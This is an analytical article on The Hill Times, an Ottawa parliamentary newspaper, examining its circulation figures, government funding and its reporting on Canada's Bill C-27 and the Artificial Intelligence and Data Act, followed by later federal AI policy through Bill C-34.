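# The Hill Times and its coverage of Canadian AI legislation

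## The newspaper, its readers and its income

The Hill Times is an Ottawa newspaper and website that covers Canada's Parliament and federal government, mostly for people who work in or near them. Jim Creskey and Ross Dickson started it in 1989. In *Why Ross Dickson and I started The Hill Times*, Creskey (2014) traced it to "a few years of sharing rides", after which they realised that they also had the same idea of what a newspaper should be. Rosaleen Dickson, who had edited The Shawville Equity, a small-town Quebec paper, for more than 30 years, helped in the early days. According to a 2018 piece in The Hill Times, she wrote a weekly column called "MPs in the Kitchen", reviewed books and helped proof the pages.

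The founders' company, Hill Times Publishing, still owns the paper. Creskey and Dickson share the title of publisher with Anne Marie Creskey and Leslie Dickson. Kate Malloy is the editor and Charelle Evelyn the managing editor. In November 2025, the company described itself as independently owned in The Hill Times' *About Us*. The owners launched Embassy, a separate publication on diplomacy, in 2004, but closed it in 2016 and moved its coverage into the main paper.

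The paper comes out in print on Mondays and Wednesdays, and its website has news every day. *Communicate with Power* (2025), The Hill Times' media kit for prospective advertisers, lists a subscriber email newsletter, Politics This Morning, at 5 a.m. on weekdays, followed by Today's Headlines at 6 a.m. and a policy newsletter at 2 p.m. The paper also produces a podcast, a twice-weekly column on who has joined or left ministers' offices, and Policy Briefings, a series of supplements that each cover one policy area. The same company publishes several specialist titles, including The Lobby Monitor, Parliament Now, a directory called Inside Ottawa, and The Wire Report, which covers telecoms, media and digital policy. Most articles in The Hill Times are for subscribers only, and everyone else gets a headline, a line or two of summary and perhaps a photo caption.

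The fate of Bill C-27, which contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), depended on a fairly small number of ministers, officials, MPs and lobbyists. The Hill Times matters to such a bill because it writes for those people. The number it reaches is harder to establish than its advertising suggests.

### What the circulation figures count

The company's most prominent figure is 44,000 copies a week. According to its media kit, it delivers 5,000 printed and 17,000 electronic copies every Monday and every Wednesday, or 22,000 per edition. An official who receives both editions is therefore counted twice, or four times if they get each edition both in print and by email. If the same people receive both editions, which seems likely, there are at most 22,000 recipients. Copy counts can also understate readership, since several people may read one printed copy in an MP's office.

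More than three-quarters of the copies are electronic. Sending another file costs next to nothing, and a delivered file may sit unopened.

The other figures vary by source. The Hill Times' *Communicate with Power*, a web version of the kit, was online in January 2026 with older audience numbers. The newspaper's advertising page with a 2023 editorial calendar was still online in October 2025, with a third set of numbers.

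| Document | Copies a week | Subscribers | Monthly web audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising page with 2023 calendar | 38,000 | 114,700 | no figure |
| Web version of the kit | 44,000 | 114,700 | 201,000 (2022) |
| Media kit, 2025 | 44,000 | 120,600 | 409,000 |
| About page, November 2025 | no figure | over 54,000 | no figure |

Some of this comes from old pages that nobody took down. The 2025 kit wasn't checked very closely either. Most of the weekdays in its editorial calendar are the ones for 2024, so it lists January 27 as a Saturday when in 2025 it was a Monday.

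The gap between 54,000 and 120,600 is too big for that explanation alone. The first figure is for "paying subscribers" and the second for "paid digital subscribers", which, according to a footnote, includes group subscriptions held by companies, governments and universities. One buyer pays for a group subscription and many people can read, so the larger figure probably counts people with access, and the smaller one may be closer to the number who decided to pay. The company defines neither figure, so the smaller one may also be out of date.

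Creskey told the news site Canadaland in 2019 that each government group package is based on "a negotiated estimate of the number of readers" (*Canadian Government Already Giving Millions of Dollars to News Organizations*). If the 120,600 includes those estimates, then buyer and seller negotiated part of that total while agreeing on a price.

University access makes it even less clear who counts as a subscriber. The University of Alberta keeps an archive of hundreds of items from The Hill Times. One of them is the Policy Briefing of March 30, 2026, The Hill Times' *Top 100 Most Influential* (2026), which any current student or staff member may use, even if they have no interest in Parliament. Only the company knows whether it counts these people as subscribers in the kit.

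The web audience figure of 201,000 comes from Google Analytics for 2022, while the figure of 409,000 has neither a source nor a year. The site's traffic may have doubled. But "unique" visitors in web statistics are usually browsers or devices, so someone who reads on a phone and an office computer counts twice. Even if all 120,600 subscribers visited every month, about 288,000 of the 409,000 would be visitors without a subscription. Those visitors see mainly headlines and summaries, because most articles are behind a paywall.

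### Who the readers are

The company describes its readers using a survey by Pollara Strategic Insights, a Canadian polling firm. In that survey, 43% of readers worked in the government sector, 16% in the private sector and 15% for associations or non-governmental organisations. Directors and consultants made up 12%, people in government relations or public affairs 11%, and MPs and their staff 3%. Of the readers surveyed, 61% made or shared in decisions, and another 27% had a consulting role in them. The survey also found that 56% had a postgraduate degree.

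Pollara did this survey in 2015, seven years before the AI bill and ten years before the kit that uses it. Since 2015, many federal officials have started working from home, and the company now sends most of its copies electronically, partly to reach them there. The mix of readers could easily have changed.

The kit also omits the sample size. Three per cent would be 30 people in a sample of 1,000 but only six in a sample of 200, which is too few to support any claim about MPs. The kit doesn't explain how Pollara found its respondents or give the wording of the question about decisions. An official who helps choose a software supplier could truthfully answer that she shares in decision-making. In the same survey, 53% of readers had responsibility for policy, 26% for event planning and 14% for procurement.

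There are only a few hundred MPs, so even if all of them read the paper, they would be a small share of a readership in the tens of thousands. The low figure for MPs and their staff is therefore less damaging than it looks. The survey loosely supports the view that the typical reader in 2015 was a public servant, not a politician. That readership is useful for AI policy because public servants draft the bills.

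### Evidence from outside the paper

All the figures so far come from a company that sells advertising. The best independent evidence is what the federal government pays for subscriptions to the paper. The government tabled its 2021-22 subscription spending in answer to a question from Rachael Thomas, a Conservative MP. The Western Standard, a conservative outlet in Alberta, published the Hill Times figures in February 2023, taking them from a story by Blacklock's Reporter, which competes with The Hill Times in Ottawa. Thirty-nine departments and agencies spent a total of $158,432 on the paper. The industry department spent $50,833, almost a third of the total, and the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, spent $14,842. The other 37 averaged about $2,500 each.

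The biggest customer, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, was the department responsible for AIDA. Its minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sponsored Bill C-27, according to a photo caption on The Hill Times' author page *Isaac Gazendam*. Older contracts make it unlikely that the department was paying to follow coverage of its own bill or to keep on good terms with the paper. The department's *Contract Details* shows that it paid $45,194 for a year's electronic subscription from February 2014, eight years before anyone tabled AIDA. It paid $48,584 for the year from February 2020. Without Ontario's 13% sales tax, the two prices are $39,995 and $42,995, which look like ordinary package prices that rose a little in six years.

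In addition to these departmental subscriptions, the government had a central contract. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Contract Details* lists its value as $584,318 from April 2019 to March 2023, or about $146,000 a year. The department, which buys for the whole government, awarded it without competition on the ground that the publisher held exclusive rights. Canadaland described the programme behind it as a bulk purchase from eight news providers, which let departments use and circulate the articles without breaching copyright. An official may therefore read a Hill Times story in a file of clippings without opening the paper, and subscriber counts would not include that reader.

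Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Contract Details* for The Globe and Mail, a national daily, lists a contract worth $6.86 million over six years, roughly eight times as much per year as The Hill Times's. The department's *Contract Details* for iPolitics, another outlet for political insiders, lists $159,815 for most of 2025-26. The years differ, but the government seems to pay about as much for access to The Hill Times as it does for its closest kind of rival.

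A search of the federal contracts database found no renewal of the central contract after March 2023. This is weak evidence that the contract lapsed, because Canadaland found the database incomplete. Individual departments have kept buying subscriptions. Privy Council Office's *Contract Details* lists a $10,744 subscription from March 2026 to March 2027, and Global Affairs Canada's *Contract Details* lists a $10,778 renewal in March 2026. The company also offers team plans to offices on Parliament Hill but does not disclose how many have signed up.

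Government departments have paid for The Hill Times for more than a decade, which suggests that people there read it. It doesn't show that the paper has influence. Evidence of that would include a minister answering a story, an amendment that followed an article, or at least an MP quoting the paper in a debate. Searches of parliamentary debates and committee hearings on AI found no MP, senator or witness who cited The Hill Times, though such searches can miss a passing mention. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2025) shows that Senator Yonah Martin relied on a column in The Globe and Mail when she pressed the government on AI rules in June 2025.

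This is less of a problem for the paper than it may seem, because a politician who wants to embarrass a minister in public has good reason to quote a newspaper that voters know, whatever she reads herself. A contributor to Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, made a similar judgment when choosing political journalists to test for bias. He wanted people with "reach outside the confines of Parliament Hill", so he left out The Hill Times, iPolitics and the parliamentary television channel CPAC. He admitted that the choice was subjective, but it matches the company's own sales pitch that its readers "are not your average Canadians". Any influence the paper has probably comes through what officials and lobbyists know and talk about, which leaves few public traces.

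### Subscriptions, advertising and public money

The company earns its money from subscriptions and advertising. It is private and need not publish its accounts, so the share from each is unknown. In 2025 a full-page colour advertisement regularly sold for $6,146, or about 28 cents for each of an edition's 22,000 copies. The selling point, as stated in the company's advertising kit, is the chance to "communicate with decision-makers before decisions are made". Embassies pay $2,000 a page to mark national days and diplomatic anniversaries. The company also sells sponsored content, meaning articles that an organisation pays for and that are labelled as such.

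The paper has also had some federal support. Hill Times Publishing received $51,948 in grants from the Department of Canadian Heritage in 2021-22, according to the Western Standard. Canadian Heritage's *Grants and Contributions* lists a later grant of $26,684 from the Canada Periodical Fund for 2023-24, but that was for The Wire Report, not The Hill Times. The fund helps Canadian magazines and non-daily newspapers, and it calculates grants for digital titles from a year's eligible editorial spending, according to the Government of Canada's *Digital Periodical* guidance.

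Less is known about wage support. The Government of Canada's *Supporting Canadian journalism* describes a refundable federal tax credit on newsroom salaries, available to qualifying journalism organisations since 2019. The credit rose from 25% of eligible pay to 35% in 2023, under the tax law published by the Department of Justice Canada. The Western Standard reported that Hill Times Publishing receives this money but gave no amount. Companies claim the credit through their tax returns, so it would not appear among published grants. If the report is right, the credit could well be worth more than the periodical grants, since salaries are a large cost for any newsroom.

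The Hill Times received about $356,000 in federal funds in 2021-22, excluding any wage credit, if a four-year contract is spread evenly over its term and none of the amounts overlap. Roughly 85% of that was payment for access to the company's journalism, and the rest was grants. The total would buy 58 full pages at the 2025 advertising rate, or a little over one page in every second edition. The Western Standard calculated a total of $794,698 by adding the full value of the four-year contract to two one-year figures, which makes the paper look more dependent on the government it covers than the annual figure does.

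## Reporting on Bill C-27, June 2022 to January 2025

The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, tabled Bill C-27 on June 16, 2022. CTV News' *Privacy bill sets out rules on use of personal data, artificial intelligence* (2022) treated it as a privacy bill with AI rules attached. That was fair, since two of its three acts dealt with personal data. Those two revived parts of a bill that had died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election. The third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

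AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to take measures against harm and biased output, according to the official summary in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). It would have covered private companies but not the government's use of AI. Companies that broke the rules would have faced fines, and the most serious conduct would have been a criminal offence.

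The bill did not define a high-impact system. It left the criteria to regulations, which cabinet could write without another vote in Parliament. Philippe Dufresne, the federal Privacy Commissioner, told MPs that regulations would also determine when an otherwise discriminatory AI decision was justified and how companies had to anonymise data (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 087*, 2023). An AI and Data Commissioner would have worked inside the industry department with whatever powers the minister delegated.

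An item in The Hill Times noted that Bill C-27 had only reached second reading nine months after its introduction. The House finished that stage on April 24, 2023, and sent the bill to the Industry committee. According to the debate summary on openparliament.ca, the Conservatives moved in June to divide it into three bills, and the Liberals called the move a filibuster.

Three of the paper's news stories on the bill are free to read in full, as undated copies on a test version of its website. Most of the others are behind the paywall. The table covers only the items discussed here, so the paper may have run stories even where the table shows a dash.

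| Date | The bill | The Hill Times |
|---|---|---|
| June 16, 2022 | Champagne tables it | – |
| Early 2023 | Second reading | Item on the slow progress |
| April 24, 2023 | Goes to the Industry committee | – |
| September 26, 2023 | Hearings begin | Story on the unpublished amendments (after September 29) |
| November 28, 2023 | Champagne sends the AIDA amendments | – |
| February 14, 2024 | Last scheduled hearing | Story on First Nations and consultation (after February 15) |
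| April 8, 2024 | Clause-by-clause review begins | Story on human rights (after April 30) |
| November 21, 2024 | Committee confirms a pause | Story by Stuart Benson (November 20) |
| December 10, 2024 | Brian Masse moves to split the bill | Nothing on the paper's AI page |
| January 6, 2025 | Prorogation | Nothing on the paper's AI page |

### The dispute over Champagne's amendments

Champagne opened the hearings on September 26, 2023, by promising eight changes to his bill, C-27 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 086*, 2023). Three concerned privacy. He would recognise it as a fundamental right, protect children's data better, and let the Privacy Commissioner settle more cases by agreement. The other five concerned AIDA. He would define classes of high-impact systems, set separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, distinguish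 companies that develop AI from those that deploy it, strengthen the AI and Data Commissioner, and bring key definitions into line with European Union law.

He had no text of the amendments to hand out. MPs would get it at clause-by-clause review, after the witnesses had finished testifying. Brian Masse, the New Democratic Party (NDP) member, asked how witnesses could respond to "the ideas you've promised when we don't have the actual amendments".

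Stuart Benson covered the dispute in the Hill Times article *‘The devil’s in the details, and we don’t have any’*. He first quoted Masse, who said that coming without details was "the worst thing they could have done" if the government wanted to move fast. Benson then summarized Champagne's promises and quoted an emailed answer from Champagne's press secretary, Audrey Champoux, who said that the government was "proactively welcoming these improvements" but did not say directly why the text wasn't ready. He then quoted Masse again at length, including his criticism of Liberal "laziness", which Masse blamed for the problem.

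The second half of the article quoted mostly civil liberties groups. The line in the headline came from Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group wanted the government to withdraw AIDA, rework it and bring it back as a separate bill. The last person quoted was Ksenia Yadav, an adjunct professor at Carleton University who also worked for a technology company. She was the only one quoted who played down the missing text, arguing that AI was changing too fast for the details to stay relevant.

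Benson represented Masse fairly, including the credit Masse gave Champagne for promising changes at all, but the story's dates are wrong. It dates the hearing to September 24, which was a Sunday, and the interview with Masse to September 25, the day before the speech he was criticising.

Benson made a more serious mistake in describing the amendments. The story referred to new duties for "high-impact" generative systems, alongside duties for general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Champagne had used "high-impact" for systems that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, whether or not they generate anything. An official or executive could easily have misjudged which software the act would cover. The story also left out three of the eight changes: the settlement powers, the split between developers and deployers, and the alignment with Europe.

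The largest omission was an order the committee made on September 28. It had met to hear Dufresne, but after his opening remarks MPs argued about the amendments while he listened. The Liberals offered to produce them "when they are available". The opposition replaced that with a deadline of five business days, by six votes to five, and the committee then ordered the minister to hand over the amendments and come back to discuss them. Late the next day, Champagne's office defied the order, saying that the full text would have to wait until the study was over. Benson reported the office's answer but not the order.

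A rival, IT World Canada, reported the order the same day. Its article *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* led with the order and explained the deadline, but had mistakes of its own. It quoted the Conservative MP Brad Vis as calling the situation an insult to the committee, but according to the transcript, his colleague Rick Perkins said this. It also said about 30 witnesses were expected, whereas Benson wrote that the committee had invited more than 90. The law firm Gowling WLG later counted 93.

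Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor, covered the substance sooner and more completely in *Why Industry Minister Champagne Broke the Bill C-27 Hearings*, published the day after Champagne's appearance. He discussed all eight promises and argued that the committee should suspend its hearings until it had the drafts, because witnesses would otherwise be discussing an outdated bill.

Geist also concluded that the department had not yet written the amendments, but the transcripts are less clear. Champagne told the Bloc Québécois MP Sébastien Lemire that he already had a draft. Two days later Ryan Turnbull, his parliamentary secretary, told the committee that the amendments were "not cooked up in the backroom". Masse's charge of laziness makes sense only if Turnbull was right, because if Champagne did have a draft, the government was withholding the amendments rather than failing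 to write them. Benson asked the minister's office about the missing text but did not mention that the minister had claimed to have a draft.

Benson's new material came from his interviews. IT World Canada got no reply from Champagne's office before it published, so his exchange with Champoux was useful, as was the office's later statement that the full text would come later. He also explained an objection that went beyond the missing text, which was that the department that promotes the AI industry would also regulate it. Konikoff and McSorley both made their case to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on November 2 (*Evidence, Number 094*, 2023), about a month after Hill Times readers had heard from them.

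Champagne sent an overview of the changes on October 3, but opposition MPs complained that it still wasn't legal text. On October 17, one MP told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the missing documents could justify a motion on parliamentary privilege, but proposed a compromise instead. IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws* reported that the argument took up 90 minutes of a two-hour session. MPs then unanimously demanded the privacy wording by that Friday and agreed to wait longer for AIDA's. The privacy text arrived on October 20 and the AIDA text on November 28, eleven weeks before the last scheduled hearing.

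IT World Canada's second report also quoted the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, which wanted to split the bill so that the privacy half could pass quickly. In Benson's story, only civil liberties groups made that demand. The business lobby's support suggested that a split might have had wide backing.

### High-impact systems and general-purpose models

The November letter from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) finally gave "high-impact" a meaning. A system would count if its intended use fell into one of seven classes:

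- decisions about employment, including hiring, pay and dismissal
- decisions about who gets a service, at what cost and in what order
- biometric identification without consent, or the use of biometric data to judge behaviour or state of mind
- moderating or ranking content on search engines and social media
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices that other law already covered
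- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals
- assistance to police in their law enforcement work

Cabinet could add, change or remove classes by regulation, after considering the effects on human rights and whether other laws already dealt with the problem.

Companies would have separate duties for general-purpose systems. Before releasing one, a company would have to assess the harms that could follow from any reasonably foreseeable use, take measures against them and test those measures. It would also need features that allowed human oversight, a plain-language description of the system's limits and risks, and an assessment by a qualified third party. If the system produced text, images, audio or video, the company would have to make "best efforts" to let people recognise the output as AI-generated, with free software if necessary. Watermarks were the obvious method,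 but the department admitted that the technology was unfinished. Any AI system that a person might mistake for a human, general-purpose or not, would have to identify itself promptly as AI.

The commissioner would take over the minister's investigative powers and could audit companies and test their systems. But the post would stay inside the industry department, and the minister would keep the power to order a company to fix a problem. These changes met part of the objection in Benson's story but left the conflict of interest in place.

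Neither of the two later stories that are openly available in full mentions the seven classes or the duties for general-purpose systems. Both appeared after the letter and quote people who thought AIDA was beyond repair, so the letter's contents were relevant to that argument.

### Consultation and the Assembly of First Nations

Benson's next Hill Times story, *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations*, followed the hearing of February 14, 2024, and examined who had helped shape the bill. The full headline attributes both quoted phrases to the Assembly of First Nations (AFN), which represents First Nations across Canada, and to civil society organisations. In the text, "democratically illegitimate" comes from Jim Balsillie, a former head of the company behind the BlackBerry phone and founder of the Centre for Digital Rights. Of the two phrases,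 only "likely", about litigation, comes from the AFN. Readers who saw only the headline, as most non-subscribers would, could easily attribute Balsillie's criticism to the AFN.

The story first covered Balsillie, who wanted AIDA separated from the rest of the bill and restarted from scratch. He accused the industry of "gaslighting" Canadians with talk of existential harms while AI was already producing discrimination in housing and employment. The story then cited a brief that the AFN had sent to the committee in October 2023. "The minister did not hear First Nations," the AFN wrote, and it warned that the bill infringed their rights, including rights over their own data. It also feared that AI would bring more racial profiling in banking, health care and criminal justice. The AFN did not answer the paper's request for comment.

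The committee brief was about four months old when Benson got the minister, Champagne, to respond to it on the record on February 15. Champagne told the paper that he took the concerns "very seriously", called the bill a "work in progress" and promised that the government would reach out to First Nations. His response is modest evidence of the paper's influence, and the promise committed him to very little.

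Champagne refused to redraft the bill. He pointed to Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal AI researcher, who had told the committee on February 5 that Canada urgently needed AI legislation and that the bill was moving in the right direction. Turnbull cited more than 300 meetings and consultations.

Benson followed Turnbull's number with an analysis by Andrew Clement, a University of Toronto professor who had gone through the department's list of 314 meetings. By Clement's count, 216 were with businesses, 28 with academics and nine with civil society groups. The first meeting took place after the government had tabled the bill. At the end of the story, McSorley also objected to the timing, arguing that consultation meant talking to people before writing the legislation.

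This story also has small errors. Its categories add up to 313, and the first meeting came exactly a week after tabling, not "more than a week". Neither error affects the main finding, that businesses had more than two-thirds of the meetings. The count can't show whose advice the department took, but it weakens Turnbull's use of the total as proof of broad consultation. This was the paper's most useful checking in the three stories, because it tested a government claim against a document.

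### The human rights story

Jesse Cnockaert's spring 2024 story in The Hill Times, *Data privacy as a human right must be recognized*, had the most legal detail. It cited McSorley first, then Yuan Stevens, a researcher at McGill University. Stevens compared AIDA with the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI outright. She said AIDA had only two tiers, uses that the law left alone and uses that needed care. She wanted a list of prohibited uses that might include facial recognition in public spaces and crime prediction.

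Cnockaert then covered the committee's April 10 amendment, which added a fundamental right to privacy to the bill's preamble. Lyndsay Wasser, a lawyer who advises technology companies, argued for a balance between privacy and business interests. Cnockaert ended with Teresa Scassa, a University of Ottawa law professor, who warned that such balancing could erode privacy.

The story also did not challenge McSorley's doubtful claim that AIDA did not mention human rights "whatsoever". The bill's definition of biased output relied on the grounds of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act. His example was facial recognition by police, which the November amendments would have put in two of the seven high-impact classes. He had a stronger point in that AIDA set no general duty to assess effects on human rights, as opposed to harm and bias. Cnockaert cited Champagne's October letter on privacy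 but not the November one on AI, so readers could not see how much of the criticism the government had tried to answer.

The Hill Times quoted Scassa on privacy, while The Logic, a Canadian business and technology news site, quoted her on AIDA. She told The Logic that the changes still left "the overall structure and approach baked into the legislation" and that there was "no prize" for being the first country to regulate.

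The paper was stronger on how the government made the bill than on what the bill would require. In Benson's autumn story, one of about thirty paragraphs lists the proposed changes. That may partly suit the readership, since an official can download the amendments but can't easily get a minister's press secretary to explain a delay. However, the amendments ran to many pages of cross-referenced motions, and a short guide would have saved those readers time. This assessment rests on only three stories. The company may have left some technical detail to The Wire Report, its specialist title on digital policy, and guest columns also covered AIDA.

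### How the bill ended

Clause-by-clause review began on April 8, 2024, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 116* (2024). Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* lists only 11 amendments that the committee considered: eight from the Conservatives, two from the government and one from the NDP. The members could not agree on a proposed tribunal that would impose privacy fines and hear appeals against the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. "Certainly, we've reached an impasse," Turnbull told them, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. AIDA came after the tribunal in the bill, so the committee never voted on the AI amendments it had fought to see.

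Some observers had expected the bill to fail. *Regulation on the Rocks*, a column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, listed delays, political instability and criticism of the bill's scope among the reasons. On November 21 the committee confirmed that it had paused its study until at least February 2025.

Benson had published a story on the subject the day before. The Hill Times' topic page, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), shows non-subscribers his byline, the date and a photo caption about Champagne announcing the bill in June 2022. The timing suggests the story covered the stalled study, but the caption does not show whom Benson quoted or what he found.

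On December 10, Masse tried to save part of the bill with a motion that would have let the committee divide it in two, with the privacy acts in a new Bill C-27A and AIDA on its own (openparliament.ca, 2024). Civil liberties groups had asked for this since at least September 2023, and so had the Chamber of Commerce. The Hill Times had quoted Masse at length when the hearings began, but its AI page has nothing on his motion and lists no stories between Benson's in November and an opinion piece on January 15, 2025. The paper probably didn't cover the motion, though it could have filed a report under politics or legislation instead.

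The prorogation on January 6, which ended every unfinished government bill, falls in the same gap. Two days later, DLA Piper told its clients in *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) that the existing privacy law would stay as it was for the foreseeable future.

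## Reporting since the bill died, January 2025 to December 2026

Prime Minister Mark Carney made Evan Solomon Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence in May 2025, four months after Bill C-27 died. Solomon is based in the industry department, which had been responsible for AIDA, but he soon signalled that the government would not bring AIDA back in full. Over the next year and a half, the government divided AI policy among several ministers and bills, and The Hill Times covered some of this work.

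The Hill Times ran at least five news stories on federal AI policy between September 2025 and March 2026. All five are behind its paywall, and the public headlines and captions show what each story was about but not how probing the reporting was.

The Hill Times' AI page is an unreliable record of what else the paper published. A copy of the page from October 18, 2025, lists nothing between September 20, 2024, and September 8, 2025, although Stuart Benson's story on the stalled committee study appeared in that period. A copy from March 3, 2026, lists nothing between October 2024 and February 2026, so it omits three news stories from September 2025. Solomon's appointment falls in both gaps, so neither copy can show how the paper covered it. The gaps also weaken the evidence that the paper ignored Brian Masse's motion to split Bill C-27.

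### Three stories in one week

On September 18, 2025, Peter Mazereeuw wrote in The Hill Times about who runs the industry department. According to the caption, the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, was one of four MPs responsible for its files. Solomon is almost certainly another, since he calls it his department. Lobbyists need to know which of the four to call. François-Philippe Champagne was responsible for all of Bill C-27, so they didn't have that problem then.

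Six days later, *Canada remains at the 'wrong end of the data vacuum'* (Benson, 2025) reported that the Liberals were previewing a "reboot" of AI and privacy legislation. The quoted phrase in the headline came from Senator Colin Deacon. According to the summary line, civil liberties groups wanted higher penalties for companies and recognition of privacy as a human right. Both the groups and the demand for a privacy right had appeared in the paper's reporting on Bill C-27.

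The caption is harder to interpret. Solomon had told reporters that the government would "resurrect, in part" its predecessor's attempt to update privacy law and regulate AI, "some time later this fall". This could mean a new AI law or only a privacy bill salvaged from the earlier package. The headline suggested an AI law, but Solomon's later testimony supports the privacy bill reading. Solomon, not Benson, set the timetable, and he missed it. The Senate of Canada's transcript of April 14, 2026 shows him still promising to put the bill forward.

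Marlo Glass's story of September 25 holds up better. Its caption reported that Canada's "top data bureaucrat" expected the government to publish its uses of AI in a searchable database soon. On February 5, 2026, Solomon told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets rules for the public service, had a public register of "hundreds of government uses of AI" (*Evidence*, 2026). The law professor Teresa Scassa called the register a beta version and noted that the government was still consulting on it.

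Glass's story covered a subject that AIDA had not addressed and that also interested MPs. At the ethics committee, the Conservative Michael Barrett raised a tax agency chatbot that, by his figures, had cost $18 million and given wrong information 66% of the time. He asked Solomon whether that was acceptable, and Solomon did not answer yes or no.

### The AI Strategy Task Force

Solomon's larger project that autumn was a new national AI strategy. He appointed an AI Strategy Task Force of 28 experts and gave the public 30 days to comment. The department received about 11,300 responses and used AI to analyse them. Solomon told the ethics committee that this took eight days, and that reading them the usual way would have taken eight months or more. He and his staff read the task force's reports themselves.

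Luc Thériault, the Bloc Québécois member, confronted the minister, Solomon, with a letter from 160 academics, lawyers, organisations and other critics. They objected to the short deadline, to leading questions that favoured business interests, and to the task force's lack of human rights and civil liberties representatives. Thériault also pointed out that the department had accepted anonymous responses, so people could have flooded it with AI-generated ones. He asked how many of the 160 Solomon had met, and Solomon replied that he did not know who they were.

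Benson had covered a very similar complaint in February 2024, using Andrew Clement's count of the government's meetings on Bill C-27. None of the five known news stories is about the task force, though guest columnists wrote about it. If the paper ran no news story on it, it missed a chance to repeat its best piece of checking, because the government had posted the responses online, where anyone could count them.

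### Legree's report and Solomon's testimony

On February 5, 2026, The Hill Times carried a report by Davis Legree of The Wire Report. According to the caption, Solomon had "confirmed to The Wire Report" that his office was developing legislation on "AI-related privacy and data concerns". He publicly said much the same several times in his testimony to the ethics committee, which began at 3:30 that afternoon, including "I'll have legislation on privacy and data."

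So Legree was right, and his caption was more precise than the September headline because it described a privacy and data bill with an AI element, which is what Solomon later described to Parliament. Solomon told MPs that he hoped the bill would deal with part of the deepfake problem and that he was considering a right to have personal data deleted. In April he told senators that the bill would protect children's information and that he was looking closely at transparency for automated decisions about mortgages and job interviews. AIDA's high-impact classes would have covered both kinds of decision.

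Other ministers were responsible for much of the subject, which the caption could not show. Solomon referred MPs to the justice minister's Bill C-16 for sexual deepfakes, to the public safety minister's Bill C-8 for cybersecurity, and to Marc Miller, the culture minister, for harm on social media. Mark Schaan, a senior official who testified with him, said it was an "open debate" whether Canada needed a general AI law when regulators could deal with AI in their own sectors.

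Scassa had reached a similar conclusion about the government's plans before it tabled its online harms bill. She told MPs that "AIDA will not be resurrected", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*. In her view, Canada did have AI regulation, but it was scattered among privacy law, guidance, standards and individual regulators. Much of it was "difficult to detect unless you follow it closely", which a newspaper for insiders could help readers do.

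By the chair's count, the committee had asked Solomon to appear 11 times. It wanted him for two hours, but he stayed at the hearing for one. In 2023, The Hill Times had covered at length a very similar procedural fight over Champagne's obligations to a committee.

### Senators and "guardrails"

Benson returned to the subject in early March 2026 with a story about senators who wanted to get "ahead of the curve" on AI regulation. The only public trace of it is a headline that appeared on the paper's website on March 4 and began "We need guardrails". "AI guardrails" was among the site's trending topics that day, but none of its ten most popular headlines mentioned AI. The story may have been only hours old, too new to make that list.

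The headline also referred to "legislative gaps", and the Senate's transcript from April 14, six weeks later, suggests that senators had reason to point to them. The full Senate questioned Solomon that day. Senator Chantal Petitclerc pointed out that AI companies in Canada had no binding duties to children comparable to those in the EU. Solomon replied that the work was divided among Sean Fraser at justice, Miller and himself. Only Fraser's bill existed. Senator David Arnot asked whether companies would go on setting their own standards. Solomon said that the government would "not rely simply on self‑regulation", but that he would wait for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess OpenAI's safety protocols before responding.

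### Bill C-34 and chatbots

That assessment followed the killings at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Solomon had summoned OpenAI to Ottawa within 48 hours and then demanded, among other things, that it set up direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The question of who should regulate chatbots was suddenly urgent, but no one was clearly responsible for answering it. In a memo to Solomon and Miller, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) argued that the next online harms bill should cover chatbots. Geist (2026) disagreed in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*.

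The government sided with Owen and Hayes. Miller introduced Bill C-34 on June 10 (Parliament of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). It was the government's third attempt at online harms legislation (Geist, *Everything All At Once*, 2026). The second, Bill C-63, had died in the same prorogation as Bill C-27.

Chatbot companies would have a duty to act "responsibly". They would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, and have crisis protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law, but it is expected to take 18 months to set up.

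The best-known part of the bill concerns social media. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) explained that large services could not give accounts to under-16s until the commission approved their safety plans. The ban might start before the commission is running. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) objected that the bill gives no criteria or timeline for exemptions, so millions of people might have to prove their age to services that later turn out to be exempt. Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor, advised MPs to delay the ban until the commission can review the plans.

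Some of this repeats the argument over AIDA. Bill C-34 leaves dozens of important points to regulations, and one Liberal MP claimed that settling them in the bill itself would take 1,500 pages. A separate commission partly addresses the old complaint that AIDA's regulator had a conflict of interest. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reported in November that OpenMedia, a digital rights group, still wants the commission to be more independent.

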